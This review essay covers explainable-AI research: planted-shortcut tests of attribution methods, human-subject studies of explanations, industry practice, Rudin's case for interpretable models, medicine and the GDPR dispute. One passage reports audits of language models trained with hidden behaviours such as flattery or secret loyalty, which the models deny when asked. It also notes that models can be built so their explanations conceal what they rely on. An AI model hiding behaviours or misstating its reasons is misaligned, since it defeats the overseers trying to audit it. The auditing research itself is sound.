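In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues built a more demanding test for text. They added new tokens, written here as #0 and #1, to copies of ordinary film reviews or Wikipedia comments, and set the labels according to the tokens. They mixed these texts into the original training data, enlarging it by 20%, and trained an LSTM and a BERT model on the result.

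They planted three shortcuts, each in a separate experiment:

- Single token: #0 means the label is 0, and #1 means it is 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The last two imitate a shortcut that other researchers had found in BERT models trained on film reviews. Those models largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", although the "3" alone does not show whether a review is positive or negative.

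To check that the networks had learned the shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues tested them on texts that all contained one. The networks got at least 99.7% of the labels right, while networks trained only on the original data got 50%. On ordinary texts, the networks with planted shortcuts were at most 0.6 percentage points less accurate on average, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the shortcuts.

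The next table shows the results for single sentences from film reviews. The score is the share of the shortcut's tokens that the method ranked at the top, looking at one word for the single token and at two words for the other shortcuts:

| Network | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
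| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BERT | Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The ranking of the methods depended on both the network and the type of shortcut. Gradient length was the worst method for the LSTM and the best for BERT, possibly because BERT's connections that bypass layers make its gradients less noisy. For the LSTM, gradient times input found every token that was a shortcut by itself, but just 35% of those that were shortcuts only in context when the texts were full-length reviews.

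Minor settings mattered as much as the choice of method. The integrated gradients in the table use a baseline of zeros. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline instead raised the score for the single token from 0.29 to 0.71. Using the padding token raised it to 0.79 but lowered the score for the ordered pair from 0.31 to 0.14. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, reduced the score for the single token from 0.99 to about 0.4.

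These results come from one training run per network, but the differences are too large to ignore. Someone who chooses integrated gradients for BERT because the method satisfies certain axioms, for example, could miss a token that completely determines the label. It seems sensible to test any method on a copy of one's own model with a planted shortcut before relying on it.

Even with a perfect score, a reader couldn't tell whether the order of #0 and #1 matters or only their presence. The reader also doesn't know how many words to look at. In the Wikipedia comments with a token in context, a reader would have to go down the LSTM's gradient ranking to the 26th word, on average, to find both tokens.

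### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, and the simulated users in one of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments likewise knew which features to look for. Ribeiro and colleagues had added ten artificial features, each twice as common in one class as in the other during training but equally common in both in the test data. A program simulating a user then compared two random forests by their explanations, distrusting every artificial feature that appeared in them. It chose the better forest more often with LIME than with the simpler removal method. However, the program recognised every artificial feature it saw, which a person may not do.

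In 2016, people hoped that explanations would reveal problems nobody had thought of, as LIME did with the newsgroup headers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this hope on photographs of dogs and on X-rays. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other pictures changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class.

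When a picture contained the tag, gradient methods usually highlighted it. They did much worse with the blurred background, even though Adebayo and colleagues knew it was there. The methods also highlighted the tag when the network did not rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues scored each heat map by its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For the dog photographs, the gradient's heat maps scored 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not.

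When a picture didn't contain the tag, the heat maps gave no clear sign that the network would rely on one. A local explanation can't highlight something that isn't in the input, so this doesn't make the heat maps unfaithful. But it means that the user has to come across an input that contains the shortcut. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the newsgroup training posts, so the chance of finding it in at least one of ten random posts is about 92%. For a shortcut that occurs in one text in a thousand, the chance of finding it in ten random texts is about 1%. Submodular pick can help, but it only chooses from texts that someone has collected and explained.

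Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without explanations. Among people who hadn't been warned about shortcuts, it fell only to 3 with each of the three types of explanation tested. Among people who had been warned, it fell to 2 only with a method called TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies. Because the user has to think of the concept first, TCAV can't reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects.

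*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. The negative result also concerns images, and a strange word may be easier to notice than a blurred background. The result is still a serious objection to the hope of 2016, because a user who already suspects a shortcut can test for it without an explanation, by adding it to some inputs and running the model. Researchers have also built models whose explanations conceal the features the models use, so a harmless-looking explanation doesn't rule out a shortcut.

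### Planted behaviour in language models

Since 2025, researchers have used similar designs on large language models, which can produce explanations in words. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to randomly chosen weights, which might, for instance, make the price of a flat count three times as much as its size. The models then had to state the weights. Their statements correlated with the weights behind their choices, while statements from the same models without this training hardly did (correlations of 0.10 and -0.01). Because the weights were random, a model could not have produced them by guessing what people usually care about.

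The planted weights did not exactly match the ones the models used, however. The correlation was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore measures faithfulness by comparing a model's statement with the weights estimated from its choices, rather than the planted ones. Otherwise a model could lose points for accurately describing the weights it had learned.

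In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), the planted shortcut is a number in an arithmetic problem that, at certain values, correlates directly with the solution. The models had learned to write out their steps, but they relied more on skipping steps when the shortcut was available.

In other tests, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and an investigator tries to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only query it, especially ones that use other models to write a wide variety of prompts. This fits the problem with rare shortcuts,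 since varied prompts make the behaviour more likely to appear.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) instead trains a limited number of the model's parameters a little further on a small, fixed set of examples. This can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the investigator doesn't know what triggers it. The method hasn't yet been compared with other ways of auditing models, and it produces the behaviour but doesn't explain it.

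### Planted shortcuts and natural ones

A planted shortcut usually makes the right answer clearer than a natural one does. In the synthetic texts of Bastings and colleagues, the special tokens determine the label and the other words don't help predict it. "Posting" was only one clue among many in the newsgroup posts, so a classifier could rely on it partly, or only when other clues were weak. Highlighted words also can't show some natural shortcuts, such as the length of a text or a grammatical pattern. Bastings and colleagues chose shortcuts made of words partly because people could hardly recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

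Failing to find a planted token therefore counts against a method more than finding it counts in the method's favour. These tests also cannot show how common shortcuts are in ordinary models, or what share of them an explanation would reveal, because the researchers choose which shortcuts to plant.

The same problem affects the tests on language models. In *AuditBench*, success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been trained into the model. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to investigate than models that had learned it from demonstrations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers usually plant such behaviours with narrow additional training, and that it is unclear whether tools that help find them would also help find behaviours that arise naturally. To find out, researchers need other evidence of what an ordinary model relies on.

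## Experiments with people

Researchers have tested whether explanations help people choose between models, predict what a model will do, and make better decisions with its advice. They ran these experiments because tests on models can show whether an explanation matches what a model relied on, but not whether it helps the reader. Many of the hopes people had for explanations in 2016 were about helping readers, such as a doctor deciding whether to believe a prediction.

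### LIME's three studies

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments in 2016. The first used their two newsgroup classifiers. The one with the higher test accuracy did worse on new web pages. They recruited crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Each worker saw explanations of both classifiers side by side for six posts, with at most six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world.

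Each of the four conditions had 100 workers. The explanations came either from LIME or from the simpler method that repeatedly removes influential words, and the posts were chosen either by submodular pick or at random. Workers were good at choosing the better classifier in every condition, and best with LIME and submodular pick. Every condition included explanations, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done with only the posts and predictions. They might not have done very well, because Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many classification mistakes on the same newsgroup data without noticing its serious problems.

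In the second experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten workers each saw ten posts with ten explanatory words per post, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, once for each worker, and showed each new version to five more people. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier needed about 11 minutes of human work. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers didn't know that those pages existed. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. With submodular pick, they removed about 200 words on average, and 174 of these were words that at least half of the workers removed.

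For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They used 20 photographs in which all the wolves were in snow and none of the huskies were, so the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, then showed them the same pictures with LIME's explanations. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. Some students might have noticed the clue on a second look even without explanations, but that probably doesn't account for the whole increase of 13.

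These designs favour LIME in two ways. First, people could recognise the flaw without understanding the classifier, because they already knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism and that snow isn't part of a wolf. LIME only had to draw their attention to it. Second, Ribeiro and colleagues didn't compare LIME with an inherently simple model, such as a linear classifier on word counts, which can list its own weights. In the experiment by Arras and colleagues, such a list exposed the reliance on names like "henry". The three studies are good evidence that explanations can reveal a flaw that test accuracy hides, but they don't show that a black box with LIME is better than a model people can understand without it.

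### Predicting what a model will do

If people understand a model, they should be able to predict its output for new inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured how much explanations improve this ability, called simulatability. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, and the analysis covers 39 tests with 2,166 answers.

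One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using the kind of recurrent network that Yang and colleagues had introduced. The other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In half of the tests, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then guessed its predictions for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and guessed again for the same new inputs. In the other half, they saw an input with the model's prediction and guessed what the model would predict for an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the original inputs, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the correct label.

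The table shows the change in the percentage of correct guesses, with 95% confidence intervals. The prototype method shows the stored training example that is most similar to the input, and the decision boundary method shows small edits that would reverse the prediction:

| Explanation | Film reviews (62.7% before) | Income (70.7% before) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
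| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | -1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on the income data had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.014). This result is not very secure, because ten independent comparisons have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by type of test instead, prototypes improved guesses about edited inputs by 9.5 points (p = 0.032).

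For text, explanations may still have a useful effect, since the interval for LIME runs from about -9 to +11 points. But if LIME had helped with film reviews as much as its results on simple models might suggest, the effect should have been easier to find. Students also saw every example twice, which alone could have improved their second guesses.

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. LIME had the highest average on film reviews, at 4.8. However, the ratings didn't predict whether students guessed correctly. For text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between -2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings therefore seem a poor substitute for testing what people can do with an explanation.

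### Deciding with a model's advice

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, gave people a task that they are bad at. Half of the hotel reviews in the experiment were genuine, and crowd workers had written the other half to deceive. A linear classifier identified 87% correctly. Each condition had 80 new crowd workers, who judged 20 reviews each. Some saw a heat map of the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier, and others saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive. These are the percentages of correct answers:

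| What people saw besides the review | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 |
| The classifier's prediction | 61.9 |
| The prediction and similar reviews | 69.7 |
| The prediction and a heat map | 72.5 |
| The prediction and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6 |

Explanations without the prediction helped only slightly. With the prediction, the heat map raised accuracy by more than ten points, but nearly all of this gain came from people more often following a classifier that was more accurate than they were. People who saw the heat map followed the classifier in 78.7% of cases. If they had done so without any idea of when it was right, they would have been correct 71.2% of the time ($0.787 \times 0.87 + 0.213 \times 0.13$), just below their actual accuracy.

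In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this problem in much of the earlier evidence. (Gagan Bansal, who led this study, is not the Bansal who worked with Hase.) They list eight studies in which explanations improved people's accuracy. In all eight, the AI system was more accurate alone than with a person making the final decision. In such a task, anything that makes people follow the AI's advice more often will raise their accuracy, even if it gives them no information.

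Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews, or to answer 20 questions from an American law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. For the reviews, people earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

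Everyone who received advice saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some people also saw LIME highlights, either for the predicted class or for both classes. A third version, called adaptive, showed the evidence for both classes only when the AI was unsure. For the law questions, one of the researchers prepared short written arguments as explanations, because no automatic method gave reasonable ones.

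On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right. When they also saw the AI's answer and confidence, they got 89%, better than people or the AI alone. Adding highlights for the predicted class gave 88%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.24). No explanation in any of the three tasks led to significantly better decisions than the answer and confidence alone. For the reviews, highlights chosen by a researcher didn't help either, although people liked them more.

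The average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and law questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI judged 42 of the 50 reviews correctly. If an explanation raised people's accuracy by one percentage point on those 42 and lowered it by five on the other 8, they would gain 0.42 correct answers and lose 0.40. Their average accuracy would hardly change, but they would be worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is usually the reason for having a person check its answers.

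Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misclassified them, highlights for the predicted class improved accuracy by 5% compared with showing confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on books, so they may have learned to rely on it less.

### Simple models

People can have trouble with simple models as well as with explanations of complex ones. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of models that researchers generally consider interpretable, and how those outputs would change if the input changed slightly. Accuracy fell as the number of operations in the calculation rose. This supports Lipton's argument that a model's type doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow it.

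*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) argues that interpretability can't be directly manipulated or measured. Its experiments therefore vary the number of features in a model and whether people can see its internals. They measure whether people can predict the model's output, how far they deviate from its predictions, and whether they notice its errors. Someone who can reproduce a model's calculation may still fail to notice when its result is absurd.

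One of the tasks was to estimate house prices. According to figures that Bansal and colleagues took from this work, the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model, and $200,000 for the model alone. People with the model would have made smaller errors on average by copying its estimates.

### Faithful explanations that don't help, and unfaithful ones that persuade

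These results don't contradict LIME's good scores in the tests on models, because an explanation can correctly identify the words a model relied on and still leave out what the reader needs to know. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Anchors gave "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for this prediction. Students then had to guess the model's prediction for an edited sentence in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words had changed. The rule may have been accurate, but it didn't apply to sentences without "bittersweet". The model classified the edited sentence as negative, and only 7 of the 13 guesses made with explanations were right.

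The heat map in Lai and Tan's experiment is an even clearer case, because it used the actual weights of a linear classifier. It showed the size of each weight correctly, but not which class the word supported. People still gained little from it when they weren't shown the classifier's prediction. Deceptive reviews apparently contained more words like "my", and one participant noticed this because one of the three training reviews had many of them highlighted. Someone who missed that pattern might not have known how to interpret a highlighted "my".

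Lai and Tan also tested a heat map that highlighted random words. People who saw it followed the classifier in 73.4% of cases, less than with the real heat map (78.7%) but significantly more than with the prediction alone. So part of the real heat map's effect may not have depended on which words it highlighted. Even people who read that the classifier was about 50% accurate followed it more than people who read nothing about its accuracy. This effect largely disappeared when the statement added that the classifier was correct 5 out of 10 times.

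A faithful explanation can also persuade people of a wrong answer. Suppose a reviewer praises the actors for three sentences and then says that the film is boring, and the classifier predicts "positive" because of the praise. A faithful heat map highlights the praise, which looks like a good reason for the prediction and may draw the reader's eye away from the last sentence. Some participants in the study by Bansal and colleagues reported using the highlights to read reviews faster, which might have made this mistake more likely.

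### Better tasks and better interfaces

One reply to the disappointing results is that researchers chose the wrong tasks and interfaces, and Bansal and colleagues partly accept this about their own experiment. On the reviews, the AI's answer and highlights were visible from the start, which made it hard for people to form an independent opinion. On the law questions, the advice was in a separate panel, and people more often reported answering first and then checking against the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues suggest showing the AI's answer only after the person has answered, or showing an explanation only when the two disagree, but acknowledge that this could slow people down.

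Similar objections apply to the other studies. Hase and Bansal's students couldn't look back at the 16 explained examples while guessing, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned. Lai and Tan gave people only three training examples and suggested teaching them what the highlighted features mean. We may also learn little about radiologists from studying crowd workers who judge beer reviews, since radiologists know much more about their task and have more to lose.

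Some evidence suggests that the choice of task matters. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people without special expertise looked for defects in 200 pictures of electronic products. Those who received explanations identified defective products more precisely than those who saw only the AI's output, and were no slower (4.50 seconds per picture against 4.61). Explanations may work better here because a person can look at a suspected defect and see whether it is real. In a film review, the highlighted words are usually present whether or not the prediction is right, so seeing them does little to confirm it.

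*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations could teach people which features of a task to focus on. This should be most useful when people and the AI are good at different kinds of cases. An experiment that measures accuracy only while the explanations are on the screen could miss this benefit.

The redesigns Bansal and colleagues tried did not significantly improve decisions. The adaptive explanations made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure, but people still had to find the right answer themselves and catch the mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

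The most recent meta-analysis also gives little reason to expect much from changing the explanation alone. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results on classification tasks from 27 articles. People did better with explained AI advice than with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than with AI advice that had no explanation (7,706 participants). The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies, whether it scored the features, showed similar examples or described what would change the prediction.

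Haag also found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result, so the true average benefit may be even smaller than the reported one. Explanations could still help a lot on some tasks and do harm on others, so the average doesn't refute the inspection result. But anyone who claims that a particular explanation helps with a particular task should have to show it in an experiment.

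### How few papers test their claims on people

Most papers on explainable AI don't include an experiment with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database for papers on explainable AI from the previous decade and found 18,254. Only 253 mentioned something like a user test or human feedback in the title or abstract. The researchers, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method on people. In an account published by the laboratory, Suh says the team had expected 30 or 40%.

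The true share is probably higher, because the search required words such as "human" or "user" to come just before words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", and it didn't include "user study". Bansal and colleagues' abstract, for example, describes "user studies" and doesn't seem to match the search terms, although their experiment had more than a thousand participants. The 18,254 papers also include some that make no claim about helping users, such as those using explanations for scientific discovery, though Suh and colleagues think these are a small minority.

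*Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* describes another search for experiments with human participants, which kept 229 of 26,290 records. That is more than the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, but the two searches used different criteria, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had evaluated a method with users. They note that even if their own count were too low by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people.

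Many of the tests they did find were weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Many simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was obviously worse. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, similar ratings didn't predict whether people could anticipate the model's behaviour.

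## What programmes, practitioners and courts found

The available evidence on who receives explanations in practice, and on what a court will accept as one, comes from a research programme's account of itself, interviews with practitioners, and legal texts. Researchers can't settle either question with experiments on crowd workers. However, most of the available evidence is less controlled than an experiment, and some comes from people assessing their own work.

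### DARPA's account of its own programme

DARPA wanted explanations that would help users understand AI systems and trust them appropriately. From 2017 to 2021, it funded eleven teams to develop explainable systems and one to study the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports about 12,700 participants in the teams' experiments. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through a study, and the rest took part unsupervised, for example through Mechanical Turk.

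DARPA originally planned for every team to test its system on one of two shared problems, but dropped the plan because a wider range of problems seemed more valuable. The wider range may have encouraged new ideas, but it makes it hard to say which team's methods worked best. The evaluators, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, scored how well the teams had designed their experiments. Gunning and colleagues give no combined estimate of how much the explanations helped, so their 12,700 participants can't be added to Haag's meta-analysis.

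Their main conclusion is that there is no universal solution. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague than to a patient, and no system can yet adapt its explanations in this way. DARPA had also asked the psychology team to build a computational model of how people understand explanations and to check it against the other teams' results. This proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead. Without a model that predicts which explanation will help which user, developers still have to run an experiment each time to find out.

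Gunning and colleagues report some evidence that explainability can improve performance, although the programme began by assuming that accuracy and explainability conflict. Training a system to give explanations gives it information that the labels don't contain, which may help it learn. They say this may not always hold, and it didn't in the experiments that Glockner and colleagues tabulated, where training on human rationales hardly changed the predictions.

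This is the managers' own assessment. Gunning created the programme and ran it until 2019, one co-author ran it afterwards, and another led the evaluation. Their admissions of failure are therefore more convincing than their claim that the programme made a "significant contribution".

Afroogh and colleagues are much more critical in their 2026 position paper. They cite Hoffman's review of 34 explainable systems published between 2019 and 2021. Hoffman sorted the explanations into seven categories, from pointing out surface features to adapting interactively to the user. Interactive adaptation helped people most in understanding a system, but it was used least. The review covers research systems from the programme's last years, so it doesn't show what companies used. Even Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, which is what companies mostly used them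 for.

### Who used explanations at work

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams didn't use explanation tools yet. They hoped that explanations would show why a model did badly on certain inputs, help it pass an internal audit, or give them something to tell customers who complained.

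The other thirty or so people described how their organisations had used explanations. The most common users were the engineers who built the models. Most often the explanations were attributions, usually Shapley values, and nobody reported deploying a global explanation. Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployments as examples. Engineers received the explanations in five, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators received them in the other three. None of the eight was meant for loan applicants or the people writing reviews.

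Some of the engineers' uses worked well. One company had trained a network to detect raised cheeks in videos of drivers, and explanations showed that it relied on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are often smiling. In 2016, people had hoped that explanations would expose this kind of shortcut. However, the company couldn't extend the method to 100 million video frames, because averaging heat maps across frames produced nothing meaningful.

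Another organisation used gradients to test a model that labels forum posts as positive or negative. Its engineers ranked the words of a post by gradient and changed the highest-ranked ones first, to find the smallest edit that would flip the label. This seems a good use of an imperfect method, because they ran the model after every edit, so a misleading score would waste some time but not lead them to a false conclusion.

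The uses by other staff are more worrying. A company that worked with banks asked risk analysts to use Shapley values to check that a credit model used the same features a person would. It had also tried LIME, but its explanations didn't match human intuition. That could be a fault in LIME, whose results vary between runs, or the model could really have been doing something unexpected. If the company chooses the method that agrees with its analysts, they are less likely to find out which. The same company used integrated gradients to show content moderators which words had led a model to flag a review as malicious.

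Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated expert judgment as the correct explanation, and that many considered it a success when a model's explanation agreed with it. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of industry practice, instead describes interpretability as a match between what the user expects and what the system does. An explanation that merely agrees with the user's expectations can prevent that match. In the three deployments for loan officers, risk analysts and moderators, the criterion for explanations was completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the right total. Any correctly calculated Shapley values pass that test, including those for models A and B, which have the same scores but respond in opposite ways to a third exclamation mark.

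Several obstacles kept explanations from the public. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation took too long and often returned the same few unusual drivers for everyone. Three organisations worried that explanations could reveal private data or the model itself. More fundamentally, organisations often hadn't decided what an explanation was for. One research scientist said that explainability was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and it sometimes became a formality.

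These interviews are weak evidence of how common any practice was. Most of the organisations with deployments belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice, and about half were academic or non-profit. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells explanation tools, led the interviews with teams without deployments. The interviews are better evidence of the obstacles, since people who work on explanations have little reason to exaggerate how hard they are to use. The interviews date from 2019, and many of the models they covered worked on tables of numbers.

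### How data scientists misread their tools

The engineers interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues described how they used explanations, but their accounts don't show whether they understood those explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed data scientists using the SHAP software and a tool that fits generalised additive models. These models add up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can see exactly what the model does by looking at the curves.

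Researchers first interviewed six people about common problems in building models. They then watched eleven data scientists explore a model with a tool for explaining its predictions, and surveyed another 197. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took the existence of a chart as a sign the model was ready to use.

Watching eleven people shows in detail how mistakes happen but gives little evidence of how often, while the survey covers more people in less depth. The finding is fairly convincing because the two agree. It also counts against blaming only post-hoc methods, because people misread the additive models' charts too, and those charts show the model itself.

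### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes when the stakes are high and use interpretable models instead. Her central argument is that a surrogate that matched the black box on every input could replace it, while any other surrogate is wrong about some inputs, and the user doesn't know which.

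Her best-known example is the prediction of reoffending. COMPAS is a commercial program that courts in the United States use for this purpose. It can take in more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that a computer learned from data on defendants in Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
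- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. They count every 19-year-old man as a risk, which is not obviously fair, but a defence lawyer can see that and object. A defendant can also check whether the court has the right number of prior offences, which is much easier than checking 130 factors for typing errors.

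COMPAS also shows how an explanation can mislead. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple statistical model to its scores and found that race had an effect in that model even after they accounted for age and criminal record. Rudin replied that COMPAS may depend on age in a way the simple model couldn't represent, in which case race could appear to matter without COMPAS using it. Her objection means the simple model couldn't settle whether COMPAS uses race, but it doesn't establish that COMPAS is fair.

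The dilemma is a strong objection to surrogates meant to stand in for the whole model, but a weaker one to explanations with a narrower scope. A deletion score correctly measures what happens when one word is removed, even though it leaves out everything else.

The more serious objection is that interpretable models can be less accurate on text. Rudin's claim that they can usually match more complex models is most convincing for data whose features are meaningful on their own, such as a person's age or number of prior offences. A single word means much less without the words around it. On the Yelp reviews, the linear model was 13 percentage points less accurate than the neural network. Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence model is easier to check than a full network, but it did far worse on film reviews than a model that used the whole review.

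But raw text doesn't always require a black box. On the newsgroup posts, the linear classifier did as well as the network, and on FEVER the single-sentence model nearly matched the full one. It therefore seems reasonable to ask anyone who wants to use a black box for an important decision to try a simpler model first and report the difference. Bhatt and colleagues found that many organisations still used older methods such as logistic regression, probably because they needed simpler models. However, Kaur and colleagues found that people can still misinterpret readable models.

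### The warning about medicine

In 2016, the MIT researchers hoped that explanations would give doctors a reason to trust a prediction. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called this a "false hope" in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They argued that doctors can't use current explanation methods to decide whether to believe a prediction about a particular patient. The alternative they proposed for hospitals was thorough testing rather than simpler models.

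One of their examples is a heat map of a chest X-ray that highlights part of a lung. The highlighted area contains both the signs of pneumonia and much that is irrelevant, and the map doesn't show which of these the network used. The doctor has to guess, and will probably assume that the network used what she would have looked for. Highlighted words in a referral letter have the same problem to a lesser degree, because a word is more definite than a patch of lung.

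Ghassemi and colleagues compare AI systems with medicines. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because it has proved safe and effective in trials. The researchers would like AI systems to be tested in the same way, on different groups of patients and, where possible, in randomised trials. They still think explanations can help developers and auditors look for faults.

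The article reports no experiment of its own, but experiments with people mostly support its argument. The doctor's job here is to catch the AI's mistakes, and participants in Bansal and colleagues' study, for example, were worse at this on beer reviews when they saw explanations.

Testing a model can't replace looking inside it. The best example is the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk because hospitals had treated them aggressively. Testing it at a second hospital would not have exposed the problem if that hospital treated them the same way. A randomised trial would have, but only after some patients had received too little care. Caruana and colleagues knew about the problem because a readable model trained on the same data contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk. This doesn't contradict Ghassemi and colleagues, because developers found the rule and nobody needed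 to show a heat map to a doctor at the bedside.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Goodman and Flaxman claimed in 2016 that the GDPR would effectively create a right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disputed this in a 2017 article whose title states that no such right exists in the regulation. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it made a particular decision.

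The regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but are not binding. Articles 13 and 14 are binding, but they apply when a company collects the data, before there is any decision to explain, so the "meaningful information about the logic involved" they require can only be about the system in general. Article 15 lets people ask for information later, but it uses the same words, so Wachter and colleagues interpreted them the same way.

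Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. A general description of a credit model doesn't help much with that. Both readings were plausible, and the text of the law didn't settle which was correct.

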